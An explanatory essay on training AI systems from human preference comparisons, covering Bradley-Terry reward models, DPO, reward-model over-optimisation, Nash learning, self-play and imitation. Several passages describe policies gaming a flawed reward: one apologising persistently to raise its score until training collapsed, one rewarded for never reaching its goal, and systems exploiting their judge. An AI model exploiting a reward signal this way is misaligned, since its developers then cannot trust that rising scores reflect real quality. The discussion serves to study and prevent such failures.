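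Other tests showed that each answer was much more useful when people compared clips instead of single frames, partly because the clips supplied context. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. On Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so the rallies were almost endless.

### What the fit assumes

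Christiano and colleagues' method turns choices into rewards by assuming the following:

- Each piece of behaviour has a hidden score, and only the difference between two scores affects the choice.
- People make errors at a rate that depends on this difference in a known way, so their errors reveal its size.
- All the judges share the same hidden scores.
- The score of a clip is the sum of the rewards for its steps.

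*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar list and notes that real preferences often violate it. Defenders of Bradley-Terry don't have to take it literally. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local approximation to a complicated process and doesn't claim that human values are a single number or follow a logistic curve. Such an approximation might rank similar drafts of an email well but fail on very different ones. But training changes the policy's behaviour, so the reward model soon has to score responses unlike those that people compared.

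The assumption about errors is the least obvious. In this model, comparisons can yield numerical scores whose distances are meaningful only if raters are somewhat unreliable. A rater who always picks the draft with the higher hidden score, whether it is ahead by 0.1 or by 10, reveals the order of the drafts but not the distances between them. The fit also breaks down, because the odds are infinite and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. A rater who makes more mistakes when two drafts are close does reveal the distances.

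Even then, the errors measure only small gaps well. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one with an even chance of losing 10 or winning w. The risk is worth taking only if w is more than 10. But people who compare the results will rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last for any positive w. If their errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, they will wrongly prefer the safe result to the win about once in 8,100 comparisons when w is 9, and about once in 59,900 when w is 11. Telling those rates apart would take more answers than anyone is going to collect. A developer can instead add up several small gaps between intermediate options, but this relies heavily on the assumption that odds multiply. People may also agree almost unanimously about something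 trivial, such as a typo, so how often they choose an option is a questionable measure of how much the choice matters.

Disagreement among raters causes another problem. Suppose half the raters love a hotel by the beach and the other half would much rather be in town. Each hotel wins half the comparisons, so the fitted gap between them is 0, just as it would be if nobody cared. Recording who gave each answer would help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a more general result: if raters are of different unknown types, pairwise answers alone cannot identify the distribution of their preferences, and a developer needs rankings of at least three responses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that a reward model fitted to pooled answers can act as a hidden rule for weighing people's interests against one another. It can also give people a reason to misreport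 their preferences. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that even without such a motive, annotators often change their answers when they believe they are shaping a learning system.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even if all the assumptions hold, comparisons between answers to the same prompt determine rewards only up to an additive constant for each prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore needed ratings to compare answers across prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the unknown constant is harmless in RLHF, because the policy only chooses among responses to the prompt it receives.

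The scale is also undetermined unless the amount of noise is known. A more general version of the model is

P(A over B) = logistic( (r(A) − r(B)) / τ ),

where a larger τ means noisier choices. Doubling τ and every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Developers usually set τ to 1, which makes the unit of reward depend on the raters. If careless raters choose the better of two drafts 73% of the time and careful ones choose it 88% of the time, the fitted gap is 1 for the first group and 2 for the second, even if both groups value the drafts identically. With the same penalty for drifting, the careful raters' reward model would therefore change the policy more.

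Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data. They call a reward *partially identifiable* if the data narrow it down to a set of reward functions but not to a single one. If people compare every possible stretch of behaviour and make logistic errors with a known τ, their answers determine the reward for every step that can occur in that environment. If they compare only complete episodes, their answers also cannot rule out added bonuses that cancel out within an episode. For example, if later rewards are not discounted, giving the holiday agent 5 points for finding a flight and taking them back at the next step leaves the total for every complete episode unchanged.

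Comparisons without errors leave the reward much more ambiguous than noisy ones do, provided the noise has exactly the assumed form. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in some environments, error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the rewards for single steps and which of those rewards are zero. Comparisons between gambles over episodes also determine the relative sizes of rewards, even without errors, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem suggests.

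Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the developer uses the reward function. If every function that fits the data has the same best policies, the developer can use any of them. Skalse and colleagues find that this is true for noisy comparisons when the policy acts in the environment where people made the comparisons, but not generally for error-free comparisons when outcomes depend on chance. Using a reward function in a new environment is also risky, because it may allow steps that were impossible in the old one, and the comparisons don't limit the rewards for those steps. These findings assume unlimited data and raters who behave exactly as the model describes, so the ambiguity will be worse in practice.

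Adding a constant to the reward for each step can also change which behavior is best when episodes vary in length. Knox and colleagues consider an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so it hurries there. If the reward is +1 per step instead, the agent does best by never reaching the goal. The two reward functions differ by 2 points per step, but this difference cancels out when people compare clips of equal length. A model that fits such comparisons perfectly could therefore reward the agent for avoiding the goal. Knox and colleagues ran into this problem in their own experiments. They suggest it may partly explain why researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, often make all episodes the same length.

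### Judging decisions by regret

The assumption that people add up rewards over a clip may also be wrong. Suppose a van gets a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches its destination. In one clip it takes two steps towards the destination, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips total −2, so a model based on summed rewards predicts that people will choose each one half the time, but most people would presumably prefer the first.

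Knox and colleagues propose that people judge *regret*, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible decisions:

regret(clip) = Σ [ V(s) − Q(s, a) ].

The sum runs over the steps of the clip. V(s) is the total future reward for acting as well as possible from situation s, and Q(s, a) is the total for taking action a and then acting as well as possible. Each term is the negative of the advantage that MacGlashan and colleagues described, except that it compares the action with the best behaviour instead of the learner's usual behaviour. The chance of preferring clip 1 is the logistic function of regret(clip 2) − regret(clip 1). The clip of the van approaching its destination has a regret of 0. The other clip has a regret of 4, because the van has used two steps and needs two more to get back to where it began. The regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip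 98% of the time.

The two models also differ in how they treat luck. If someone buys a lottery ticket and wins, the sum of rewards is high, but the regret is also high because buying the ticket was a bad decision. Preferences based on regret are in effect preferences between gambles. Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, these preferences identify the best policies even when people make no errors, which preferences based on summed rewards do not guarantee.

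The researchers tested both models on people using a delivery game on a grid of 100 squares. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination, lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a small amount for each move. Participants learned these values and played the game before comparing clips. The researchers removed people who did badly on questions about the rules or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people. The average loss for predicting a held-out answer was 0.57 with regret and 0.62 with summed rewards, while guessing would give 0.69. These losses mean that the regret model typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 57%, and the summed-reward model about 54%, so both left most of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

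The regret model had a larger advantage when data were scarce. It led to nearly optimal policies more often with roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, while both models always did with about 180 or more. But the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without them, that model did worse than random moves. One drawback of the regret model is that it assumes people can recognise the best action. Another is that fitting it requires an estimate of the best possible future reward under each candidate reward function.

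Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to make people's answers fit the model. After training in either the regret or the summed-reward model, participants closely followed it. They also did so when the researchers showed them the model's relevant quantities for each clip. Changing only the wording of the question helped too, but not reliably for every model. In a follow-up where participants had to learn a model and then apply it to a new task, they failed to follow one of the models at all, perhaps because the session was too tiring. So the question and the instructions partly determine what a comparison means.

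For chatbots that answer one prompt at a time, the choice of model makes little difference. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains that the two models are equivalent if both clips start in the same situation, run to the end and involve no chance. The choice matters more when a rater compares two partial records of an agent booking a holiday, because one may show a cheap flight booked while the other shows a better plan still in progress. A developer then needs to know whether the rater is judging the result so far or the decisions.

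### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found a way to fit the scores and train the policy in a single step, which they called Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO. Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the original system gives response y to prompt x, and let π(y | x) be the probability under the new policy. RLHF maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β·log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ],

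where β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. The average of the logarithm is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far the new policy has moved from the original. For any reward function r, the best policy is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x)·e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that rises steeply with its reward, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Computing Z(x) would mean adding up a term for every possible response, which is impractical. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

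r(x, y) = β·log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β·log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when someone compares two responses to the same prompt. Substituting the rest into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

−Σ log logistic( β·log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β·log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] ).

This loss contains only the two systems' probabilities and people's choices. A developer can minimise it without a separate reward model and without generating new responses during training.

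Suppose the original system is equally likely to write drafts A and B, and people prefer A 73% of the time, which gives a score gap of about 1. With β at 0.5, the new policy should be e², or about 7.4, times as likely to write A as B. With β at 0.1, the ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the penalty is weak, the policy can therefore almost always choose A over B even when only a modest majority of raters prefer it.

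Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. When they used GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a standard RLHF algorithm. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time.

DPO does not train a separate reward model, but it keeps the hidden score, which is now β·log(π/π₀). The DPO paper proves that, under mild assumptions, this expression can represent any Bradley-Terry reward function, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO therefore still assumes that a hidden score exists, that judges' errors reveal its size and that the judges share it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that DPO also faces the question of whose preferences count. Methods that drop the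 hidden score need a different objective, such as winning a comparison game.

### Pushing the fitted score too far

A reward model is accurate at best for responses like those people compared, and training pushes the policy towards whatever the model scores highly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy apologised persistently, its predicted reward rose, and the training run collapsed. Researchers call it *over-optimisation* when the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls.

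Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human answers would have cost too much, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human judges. Its scores counted as the truth, and its choices between pairs of responses trained smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest score. They measured the distance d from the original policy as the square root of the KL divergence. The true score R followed

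R = d·(a − b·d) for the best of n responses, and

R = d·(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the reward model. The first formula reaches its peak at d = a/(2b). If a is 1 and b is 0.25, to take invented values, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses. Picking the best of about 24 million would be no better than picking at random. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, then confirmed that it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

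Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the true score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. Penalising the policy for drifting had the same effect on the true score as stopping early, though this may depend on the training settings.

Because the true score falls, the fitted score cannot simply be the true score plus independent, normally distributed errors, as in the earlier example of 1,000 options. With such errors, harder optimisation would make the fitted score overstate the gains, but the true score would keep rising. One possibility is that the fitted score overvalues apologies, since that error grows as the policy apologises more.

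Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses, and it carries no information about the rest. At best, then, the policy can pick the best of the compared responses that suit the prompt. The best of N random draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by at most s·√(2·log N), which grows very slowly. A limit K on the KL divergence sets another ceiling, s·√(2K). Together these give

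gain ≤ s·√( 2·min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the share of responses that suit a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can get within a constant factor of this ceiling, even if the answers contain Bradley-Terry errors. The formula suggests how far a developer should let the policy drift. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by only about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, and any further drift brings a risk of over-optimisation with no prospect of a larger gain.

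The researchers tested the predicted growth using a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge. They trained smaller reward models of three sizes on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to choose among 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They recorded the highest true score each reward model reached at any level of optimisation. For the smallest model with error-free answers, a curve based on √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. When the judge made Bradley-Terry errors, which changed about a third of the answers, the √(log M) curve still explained roughly 95% to 96%. A curve based on log M did nearly as well in most tests, and slightly better for the smallest model with noisy answers. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4,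 so the experiment shows that returns diminish very steeply, but it leaves some doubt about the exact formula.

They used a model in place of human judges, as Gao and colleagues did, and they did not train any policies. Both of their optimisation methods reweighted or selected responses the original system had already produced. Reinforcement learning can reach responses the original system would almost never write, where there is even less data to train a reward model.

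Removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem. Aouad and colleagues cite *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), which found that quality also rises and then falls with methods such as DPO. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes. Reward models that reason before they judge do better on validation tests, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy trains against them. Collecting new comparisons of the policy's latest behaviour and retraining the reward model slows over-optimisation, as Christiano and colleagues' Pong experiment would suggest, but each round helps less than the one before.

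## The case for training without any numerical utility

Direct Preference Optimization still relies on an implicit numerical reward. Christiano has proposed dropping the reward and training on the comparisons themselves. The developer then has to decide what the system should aim for when people's choices don't form a ranking.

### The comparison game

Christiano starts with a function C(a, a′) that compares two actions and returns a number between −1 and 1. The number is positive if a is better than a′, and it grows with the size of the difference. Swapping the actions must reverse the sign, so C(a, a′) = −C(a′, a). A judge who favours whichever action comes first will break this rule, but the developer can ask in both orders and take half the difference between the two results. The developer can also limit C to −1, 0 and 1, which may be easier for the judge.

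In each round of training, the system draws a and a′ independently from its current policy. The developer adjusts the policy to raise the average of C(a, a′), counting only the effect on a (the gradient in the first argument alone). This shifts the policy towards actions that beat its present behaviour. Counting the effect on both arguments would achieve nothing, because C always averages 0 over two draws from the same policy. An evolutionary search can do the same by measuring each candidate's average result against random members of the current population. Christiano considers this a very simple change to existing training methods because one learner plays both sides.

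Suppose C(a, a′) = V(a) − V(a′) for some score V. The adjustment affects only V(a), so the training step is the usual one for raising the average of V. Maximising a score is therefore a special case of training to win comparisons.

If preferences run in a circle, no action is preferred to all the others. Christiano therefore treats C as the payoff of a zero-sum game, in which two players each choose an action and one player's gain is the other's loss. He argues that if training converges, it converges to the game's *minimax equilibrium*, a policy that at least breaks even on average against every opponent. Once training has stopped changing the policy, no action can have a positive average payoff against it, because training would otherwise still be making that action more likely. Since C reverses sign when the players swap, the policy's average payoff against any action is at least 0. This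 argument works for a policy that is a simple list of probabilities, all above zero. A neural network might also stop at a point where no small change helps but a large one would.

### A cycle worked through

Suppose people compare three drafts of an email. They prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 80% of the time and C to A 70% of the time. The margin of a win is the winner's share minus the loser's, so the margins are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. In a three-way cycle, the equilibrium gives each draft a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. A, B and C therefore have probabilities in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4 to 0.2, or 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The table shows how each draft does against this mixture.

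| Draft | Margin against A (played 1/2) | Margin against B (played 1/3) | Margin against C (played 1/6) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2/3 − 0.4/6 = 0 |
| B | −0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.2/2 + 0.6/6 = 0 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.4/2 − 0.6/3 = 0 |

Every draft scores zero against the equilibrium, so no draft or mixture of drafts can beat it. A policy that always chose A would lose to C by 0.4.

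A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair puts B about 0.41 above A and C, which tie. It predicts that people will choose B over A 60% of the time, but they actually do so 40% of the time. The ranking also depends on which pairs people compared. A ranks highest if nobody compared A with C, B if nobody compared A with B, and C if nobody compared B with C. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses a similar cycle to make this criticism of RLHF. However, the comparison game needs the margins for all three pairs, so a developer with no data on one pair still has to guess its margin.

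A group's preferences can form a cycle even if every individual is consistent. If a third of people rank the drafts A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. The cycle in the table is stronger, with majorities that add up to 210%. Someone with a fixed ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so the total can exceed 200% only if some people contradict themselves.

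### Throwing away strength

If a single judge has circular preferences and answers only 1 or −1, all three margins are 1 and the equilibrium plays each draft a third of the time, so discarding strength changes the mixture. Christiano still thinks the result is fine for most of the uses he has in mind, because no alternative *reliably* outperforms any action in the equilibrium. If x is in the equilibrium and y is some other action, there is a plausible third action against which x does better than y. For example, C beats A, but A does better than C against B. Christiano says this is nearly enough to make him happy with an AI's behaviour. In equilibrium, x also does at least as well as y on average against the system's own choices.

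Later work supports him on a related point. The *Smith set* is the smallest group of answers whose members each beat every answer outside it. If a fourth draft lost to A, B and C, the Smith set would be A, B and C. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, prove that if there are no exact ties, the equilibrium uses only answers in the Smith set, even when the payoff records only which answer the majority prefers and not the size of the majority. So a rough measure of strength can change how often the system gives each answer in the Smith set, but it cannot make the system give an answer that loses to all of them.

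The proportions within the mixture do depend on averaging numbers. *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (Barakat, 2026) shows that in games with continuous choices, purely ordinal answers determine the equilibria in which nobody randomises, but not every equilibrium defined by average payoffs.

### The same idea in voting and bandit problems

Voting theorists found this equilibrium long before anyone used it to train language models. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) credits it to work by Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984. Voters rank the candidates, the margins between each pair of candidates become the payoffs, and the equilibrium probabilities form a *maximal lottery* that picks the winner. A candidate who beats every other head to head, called the *Condorcet winner*, wins with certainty.

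Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery exists. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, add that it is almost always unique and that linear programming finds it efficiently. They also prove that maximal lotteries are the only method that is consistent in two ways. First, if two separate electorates would each choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they vote together. Second, a group of similar candidates does not distort the choice among the rest. No method without randomness meets both conditions. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, extend the proof from an idealised electorate, described only by fractions of voters, to finite numbers of voters.

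Treating similar candidates consistently is useful for language models, which can write many slight variations of one answer. If the system produces a hundred copies of draft A, the equilibrium splits A's probability of 1/2 among them and leaves the probabilities of B and C unchanged. A reward model fitted to random pairs from the enlarged pool would rank C highest instead of B, because B and C would now be compared mostly with copies of A, which C beats.

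Machine learning researchers came to the equilibrium through *dueling bandits*, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks two actions and sees only which one wins. Many earlier methods looked for a Condorcet winner, but there may not be one. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) proposed the *von Neumann winner*, a randomised policy that beats or ties every other policy. The paper let the best action depend on context, just as the best answer depends on the prompt. One of its algorithms runs two independent copies of a standard learner against each other, according to the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018).

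### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) applies the game to language models. It replaces the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes two answers together and estimates the probability P(y ≻ y′ | x) that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′ as a response to prompt x. The preference model can represent a cycle of preferences because it doesn't score each answer separately. A developer can start with a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers, then improve it with human comparisons.

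Write P(π ≻ π′) for the chance that an answer from policy π beats one from policy π′. The goal is the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

π* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) ].

This is Christiano's game on a different scale, with 1/2 as the break-even point instead of 0.

Like RLHF, the method penalises drift from a reference policy μ, usually the original system, but it penalises both players. The payoff becomes

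P(π ≻ π′) − τ·KL(π, μ) + τ·KL(π′, μ),

where KL is the same measure of drift as in RLHF and τ sets the size of the penalty. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, describe it with a formula equivalent to

π*(y) ∝ μ(y)·e^(P(y ≻ π*)/τ).

RLHF's best policy has the same form, but with a fixed reward in place of the answer's win rate against the policy itself. So Nash learning does use a number for each answer during training, but that number is only the answer's chance of beating the policy's current answers, and it changes as the policy changes. Over-optimisation remains possible because the preference model can still be wrong, which is one reason to keep the penalty.

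### Going round in circles

Training may not converge. If a system mostly writes draft A, training pushes it towards C, then B, then back towards A, and it may keep circling the equilibrium. With some standard algorithms, the average of all past policies does converge, but using that average means storing many versions of a large model.

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, avoids this by having the current policy play against a blend of itself and the reference policy. They prove that after T steps the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the latest policy is at most

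8 / (τ²·(T + 1)).

With τ at 0.1, about 80,000 steps are enough to guarantee a divergence of 0.01. The proof covers policies that list a separate probability for every answer, which a neural network does not do.

The experiments compared versions of the method on summarising text, with a large language model as the judge. The version whose opponent was mostly the current policy, with a weight of 0.125 on the reference policy, beat an RLHF system 59.8% of the time. Pure self-play, with no weight on the reference, beat it 48.9% of the time. A system trained only to beat the reference policy did so 94.3% of the time but won 14.8% of its comparisons with RLHF, so training against one fixed, weak opponent was a poor way to learn to write good summaries.

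The 59.8% is the best of a dozen variants, and other weights between 0.25 and 0.5 gave 50.1% to 56.1%. Munos and colleagues say the experiment doesn't show that Nash learning is superior, because the RLHF system used a different learned model of people's preferences and they did not tune the methods carefully.

### Self-play

Later methods are simpler. Typically, the system writes several answers to a prompt, a judge compares them, and training raises the probability of the answers that won most often. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li et al., 2026) describes several of these methods. SPO uses win rates as rewards for a single learner, and SPPO updates the policy according to measured win rates. INPO fits the policy to pairs of answers without estimating each answer's win rate. MNPO adds more players, which may be earlier versions of the system or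 different systems.

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) adapted self-play to image generators in *Towards General Preference Alignment*. Moving directly to the best reply to the previous policy can be unstable, because the new policy may be very different from the old one. To steady training, their method adds a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. A separate penalty for moving away from the reference policy discourages the system from exploiting the judge. They report that the method consistently outperformed earlier preference-based methods on two versions of the Stable Diffusion image generator.

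Self-play can also fail because the system never tries the answers that would be most useful to learn from. Nan and colleagues prove that the number of samples INPO needs can grow exponentially as the penalty β for leaving the reference policy shrinks. In their constructed example, with β at 0.01, the method has at least a 90% chance of still being far from equilibrium after about 1.8 billion samples. With β at 0.1, the bound is too small to matter. They propose training a second policy to find opponents that expose the poorly explored parts of the game, and they prove that this removes the exponential growth. A practical version improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model more than the RLHF and Nash methods they compared it with. Repeated rounds of DPO have a similar exploration problem, so it is not specific to methods that give up scores.

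### A leader and a follower

In December 2025, Pásztor and colleagues proposed a game in which the players take turns. A Leader answers the prompt, and a Follower sees that answer and tries to write one that people will prefer. The Leader learns to give answers that are hard to improve on. The name comes from Stackelberg games in economics, in which one player commits to a move before the other chooses. Leaving out the penalties, the objective is

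max over π of [ min over ω of P(y ≻ y′) ],

where the Leader's policy π writes y and the Follower's policy ω writes y′ after reading y.

In the cycle with margins of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, the best reply to A is C, which leaves A with 30% of the votes. The best reply to B is A, which leaves B with 40%, and the best reply to C is B, which leaves C with 20%. The Leader therefore chooses B and the Follower replies with A, and neither needs to randomise.

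The Follower also helps when a system trained on many people's preferences has to serve one person. Suppose the user's favourite is A in the example of three equal groups with opposite rankings. The Nash policy picks each draft a third of the time, so the user has a 56% chance of seeing A within two attempts and 70% within three. With a Leader and a Follower, the chances rise to 67% and 100%, because each reply moves one step around the cycle.

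Pásztor and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters and judged the results with a preference model fitted to NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 ratings. The Leader tied with a Nash-MD system, winning 50.3% of comparisons. The Follower beat Nash-MD 59.4% of the time and a standard RLHF system 65.6% of the time, but it had the advantage of a draft to improve. Training for that role mattered, because when the Nash-MD system tried to improve its own answers, the revisions beat the originals only 49.3% of the time. Training also used preferences estimated from HelpSteer2, so these figures measure how well the systems met the training objective more than how much people would prefer their answers.

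A larger test started from an 8-billion-parameter model and used AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares answers. After a correction for the judge's bias towards long answers, the starting model won 8.8% of comparisons, the Leader 35.0%, the Follower 44.6% and a DPO model from the same starting point 33.4%. Without the correction, the DPO model did best, with 40.2% against 34.5% for the Follower. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions, the Follower scored 61.9%, below the starting model's 67.5% and the DPO model's 75.2%. The starting model also lost accuracy when it was used as the Follower, so the longer prompt may explain some of the drop. The DPO model was trained on answers and feedback from stronger models, so the comparison is uneven.

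### Random answers

Pásztor and colleagues object that a Nash policy may have to randomise, which is undesirable when people need consistent answers. For example, two patients who ask a medical system the same question should not get different advice because of chance.

This problem arises only for questions without a Condorcet winner, an answer that beats all the others. Shi and colleagues show that when there is one, the equilibrium without penalties always gives that answer. Ordinary RLHF also leaves a language model's output somewhat random, because the penalty for drifting from the original model keeps several answers possible.

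Munos and colleagues see the mixture as an advantage when people disagree. In their example, three types of people each have one strong preference, and together these preferences form a cycle over three answers. If the types make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, the equilibrium gives the answers with probabilities of 34%, 34% and 32%. A reward model scores one answer slightly above the others, and a policy that maximises the reward always gives that answer. If the types shift to 34%, 33% and 33%, the equilibrium barely moves, but the reward-maximising policy switches to a different answer. The mixture suits matters of taste better than questions where a wrong answer does harm. A developer who wants a fixed answer can use the Stackelberg version.

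### Too cautious, or not cautious enough

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, call Nash learning "intrinsically more pessimistic" than training on rewards. Nash learning trains a policy to do well against its strongest possible opponent, but a person who asks for an email isn't looking for another draft that beats it. In the worked cycle, a policy that always chooses B wins 57% of the time against a draft picked at random from the three, while the equilibrium policy wins only 50%, counting a draft's comparison with itself as a tie.

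A defender can reply that B's 57% depends on the pool. If the pool contained many copies of A, B would lose most of its comparisons, while the equilibrium would still break even. Christiano goes further and thinks the minimax equilibrium is the only solution that could be sensible when preferences come as comparisons, though he allows that it may not be.

Another solution, from Koriyama and Liang, starts with an answer and repeatedly replaces it with a new one, favouring answers that people prefer to the current one. The system then gives each answer as often as it would appear in the long run. If the three drafts are equally likely at first and the log odds measure preference, the long-run probabilities of A, B and C are about 32%, 40% and 28%. So two reasonable methods without scores make different drafts the most likely, and we can't tell from the comparisons alone which method is right.

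Horwitz and colleagues have the opposite complaint, that Nash learning isn't cautious enough. It protects against the worst opponent but averages over prompts and people. A policy that usually wins but occasionally writes something catastrophic can have the same win rate as one that never does, because a catastrophe counts as a single loss. They give bad comparisons extra weight in the payoff and prove that self-play still works. In their experiments, safety improved with no statistically significant loss in the overall win rate. The extra weight helps only if the judge detects the danger.

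### Keeping a target mix of answers

Suppose 51% of people prefer one answer to another. The equilibrium without penalties always gives the majority's answer. Some researchers would rather have the system give the answers in proportion to people's preferences, here 51% and 49% of the time. If there are more than two answers and the Bradley-Terry model holds, they want each answer's probability to be proportional to e^r, where r is the answer's score.

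Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff based only on the ratio between two answers' target probabilities can make the target the game's unique equilibrium for every possible target. They consider this ratio because comparisons reveal it when Bradley-Terry holds. They find a payoff that works if it may also depend on the total number of possible answers, but for a language model that number is unknown and enormous. They cite a modified form of RLHF that can match the target, so methods with scores have an advantage on this point.

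How much this matters depends on whether the proportions are worth keeping. If 20% of raters prefer an answer because they missed an error in it, giving that answer 20% of the time is a mistake. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy also keeps some variety in the answers, but the mixture depends on that policy and the chosen value of τ as well as on people's preferences. The equilibrium is unique only for a given set of choices by the developer.

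Shi and colleagues also find that the guarantee about the Smith set requires P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) to add up to 1, which several preference models in use do not ensure. Asking the model about each pair in both orders and averaging, much as Christiano suggested for C, would correct this.

### Whether cycles explain the gains

The main theoretical reason for dropping scores is that they cannot represent cycles, but cycles may not be why game-based methods sometimes do better in experiments. Koriyama and Liang study a payoff U(x, y) that measures how strongly people prefer y to x. If U is the difference between two scores, the penalised game and RLHF have the same solution, and if U is close to such a difference, their solutions are close. In one natural way of computing the equilibrium, the first step is approximately RLHF with each answer's average advantage over the reference policy as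 its reward. Cycles affect the result only from the second step on, and when they are weak, two steps capture most of their effect.

The gains have other possible explanations. Self-play methods keep collecting judgments of the system's latest answers, which also helps ordinary reward models. A judge that reads two answers together may notice more than a reward model that reads one at a time. The Follower gets a second attempt. Hu and colleagues use a loss with the same logistic form as DPO's but replace the reference policy with a blend of the reference and previous policies, so their improvement is hard to attribute to abandoning Bradley-Terry. An experiment to show that cycles are responsible would have to vary how circular the preferences are while keeping the judge, the number of comparisons and the sampling the same.

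### Learning by imitation

A system can also learn without scores by copying someone who does the task well. Christiano's example is a person who stacks blocks quickly into a tower that stays up 99% of the time. The system is clumsier, and its towers always fall when it stacks quickly. It would do best to stack slowly, but the person never does this. If the system imitates the person, it is more likely to stack quickly and knock the tower over, which the person does 1% of the time. The KL divergence from the person's behaviour is log(1/0.01), or about 4.6, for always stacking quickly and failing, but infinite for stacking slowly.

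The expert could work in a way the system can copy, but finding one may be harder than doing the task. Christiano has suggested training a second model to tell the person's behaviour from the system's, and using its output to help the person act more like the system. He thinks this faces many challenges. The second model could also judge the system and reward it for passing as human, and Christiano suggests giving it two records at a time and having it pick out the person's. He doesn't know whether this would be more reliable than judging one record at a time. Either way, the judge may miss that a picture is a modified copy, and the developer can't help by showing it how the system worked, because that would reveal which picture came from the machine.

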